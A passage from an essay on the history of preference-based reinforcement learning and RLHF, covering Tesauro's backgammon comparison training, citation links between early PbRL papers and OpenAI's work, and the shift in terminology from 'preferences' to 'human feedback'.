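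Knox and others later applied a related idea to comparisons. Their 2022 regret model also scores actions by their advantage, but relative to the best policy instead of the current one.

Christiano and colleagues knew of TAMER but deliberately took a different approach. Deep reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person can watch and reward, so they asked people to compare only a small sample of it. Ziegler and colleagues, who worked on language models at OpenAI, later ran into the problem of shifting standards themselves. They first asked labellers to score texts from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted as the policy changed and labellers adjusted to its new output, so they asked labellers to choose the best of several texts instead. They do not cite MacGlashan's experiment, so they probably found the effect independently.

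### Comparisons in backgammon

People had also trained programs on comparisons long before 2011. In the 1960s, Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted its evaluation of positions by comparing experts' recorded moves with the alternatives. *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (Tesauro, 1988) did something similar for backgammon with neural networks.

Tesauro's earlier network had learned from numerical scores for moves. He abandoned scores, arguing that an expert would have to score a huge number of moves, including obviously bad ones, and that experts do not naturally think in absolute scores. He recorded 400 games in which he played both sides. Each position offered about 20 moves, and the network learned to prefer the position after his chosen move to those after the other moves.

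A network that takes two positions and picks one might rank A above B, B above C and C above A. To prevent this, Tesauro built his network from two identical halves. Each half reduces one position to a single number, and the output depends on the difference between the two numbers. With the usual logistic output unit, the network computes the Bradley–Terry formula, and each half acts as a reward model.

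On the largest and hardest group of test positions, the new network chose the expert's move 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the old one, even though the new network had about 300 weights instead of 8,000. The complete program won 64% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, up from 59%.

The network learned from an expert's own moves, and nobody judged what it did, so this was not yet PbRL but something closer to learning from demonstrations. There is also no sign that it influenced RLHF. Lambert and colleagues cite Tesauro, but for a later backgammon program that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning.

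### Who cites whom

The best evidence for Kaufmann's account is the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. They also explain what they changed, which makes these citations stronger evidence than a place in a long list of references, though researchers sometimes describe their own method in terms of older work they discovered only after having the idea.

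Christiano and colleagues cite the German group's 2012 framework only as work on the general problem of learning from preferences. They did not use its partial order or its policy iteration.

The language-model papers stop citing this older work. Ziegler and colleagues mention "a long history" of learning reward models from people, but their examples begin in 2017. They credit Christiano's paper for the comparisons. They cite nothing by Akrour, Cheng, Fürnkranz, Wilson, Wirth or Knox. The only paper they cite with "preference-based" in its title is a 2019 paper by Gao, Meyer and Gurevych on summarising several documents.

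Stiennon and colleagues do not cite any of the six either. They trace their reward model to *learning to rank*, the branch of machine learning used to order search results, and cite a 2011 textbook and Joachims's research on search-engine clicks. For their decision to collect comparisons instead of scores, they cite a 2019 paper on evaluating dialogue systems.

The older field had drawn on the same research. Ranking search results was a standard example in Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's *Preference Learning*, and the French group fitted its first utility function with a ranking support vector machine. The methods of 2011 and 2020 are therefore similar partly because both drew on this research.

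The earlier research may have had an influence even where it isn't cited. Christiano and Amodei worked on the 2017 paper and on both language papers, and Christiano led the team that wrote the second. They had already built their own version of Akrour's loop, so they had no need to look it up again. But later readers could easily take 2017 as the beginning. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the InstructGPT paper is among those that cite the 2017 paper as the founding work of RLHF.

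### Six ideas and what became of them

| Idea | First use in PbRL | What happened to it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judgement | French and German groups, 2011 | carried over | Christiano and colleagues say that they follow Akrour and Wilson |
| Fitted utility | French group, 2011 | carried over, with a neural network | the same statement about Akrour, though Stiennon and colleagues credit learning to rank |
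| Active queries | Akrour's APRIL and Wilson's method, 2012 | simplified in 2017, then dropped for text | Ziegler and colleagues mention them only as future work |
| Noisy judges | Wilson's method, 2012 | kept, but with a formula from elsewhere | Christiano and colleagues cite statisticians and psychologists for it |
| Partial orders | German group, 2012 | dropped | Christiano and colleagues discard pairs that a judge cannot compare |
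| Direct policy learning | Wilson's method, 2012 | probably found again in 2023, as DPO | DPO's derivation starts from a reward and a KL penalty, not from a target policy |

The history of *active queries*, questions that the program chooses for what the answers will reveal, is unusually well documented. Christiano and colleagues describe their selection rule as similar to one that Daniel and colleagues published in 2014. They add that choosing questions by the expected value of the information would be ideal, citing APRIL, but they left this to future work. Two years after Christiano and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that collecting judgements in batches would suit such methods well, though they did not try any.

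The evidence that RLHF drew on earlier PbRL research is weaker for its handling of noisy judges. Anyone who works with human answers has to allow for mistakes, including both the founders of PbRL and the builders of reward models. Christiano's formula comes from Bradley and Terry and from Luce and Shepard's work on choice, so the earlier PbRL models may not have influenced it.

Later work dropped partial orders but still faced the problem they were meant to solve. Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers often had to choose between summaries with different faults, and that even honest labellers could not do this consistently. They suggested asking labellers to describe or correct a summary's faults, rather than letting them call two summaries incomparable.

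Direct policy learning was rare for years before DPO, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. Wilson's method and DPO both work without a separate reward model but have little else in common.

The KL penalty is a clearer case of resemblance without documented influence. Ziegler and colleagues credit Jaques for the idea, and there is no reason to doubt them. OpenAI's researchers could have taken it from the 2016 paper by Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, which Christiano and colleagues cited and whose policy update has the same form.

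### From "preferences" to "feedback"

Both founding papers of 2011 had "preference-based" in their titles, and the German group's longer 2012 version had "preference-based reinforcement learning". The 2013 Prague workshop, which covered more than comparisons, used the broader phrase "reinforcement learning with generalized feedback". That phrase sounds like RLHF, but it does not specify that the feedback comes from people, and no known document connects it with OpenAI's later wording.

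Researchers who used direct rewards came closer to the modern name. In January 2017 MacGlashan and colleagues wrote of reinforcement learning "from human trainer feedback". *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep networks, describes TAMER as an approach to "reinforcement learning from human feedback". It also contrasts its use of direct feedback with attempts to learn human preferences. In early 2019 the phrase could therefore refer to training that did not use comparisons.

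Soon afterwards, OpenAI's paper titles changed from "human preferences" (2017 and 2019) to "human feedback" (the papers on summaries and InstructGPT), although labellers were still comparing or ranking responses. Kaufmann and colleagues date the term RLHF to papers from 2021 and 2022 and say that it first meant the same as PbRL. They may be right about when it became a label for learning from comparisons, but the phrase itself is older.

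Kaufmann and colleagues treat PbRL as a part of RLHF. For them, PbRL covers relative judgements, such as comparisons and rankings of trajectories and preferences between states or actions. RLHF also covers scores, good-or-bad labels, corrections, advice, implicit signals and comments in ordinary language. They present this as their own reading of current usage, and other researchers define the terms differently. Some reserve PbRL for methods that learn a policy directly, and associate RLHF with reward models and deep networks. That definition would count DPO as PbRL but exclude the French group's 2011 method.

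The date of origin also depends on the definition. If RLHF means training on comparisons, Kaufmann's date of 2011 is reasonable. If it includes every kind of human feedback in Kaufmann's scheme, Cobot was an example in 2000. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's rewards in 2025 would also count, and they are more like Cobot's hugs and spankings than a comparison of two responses.
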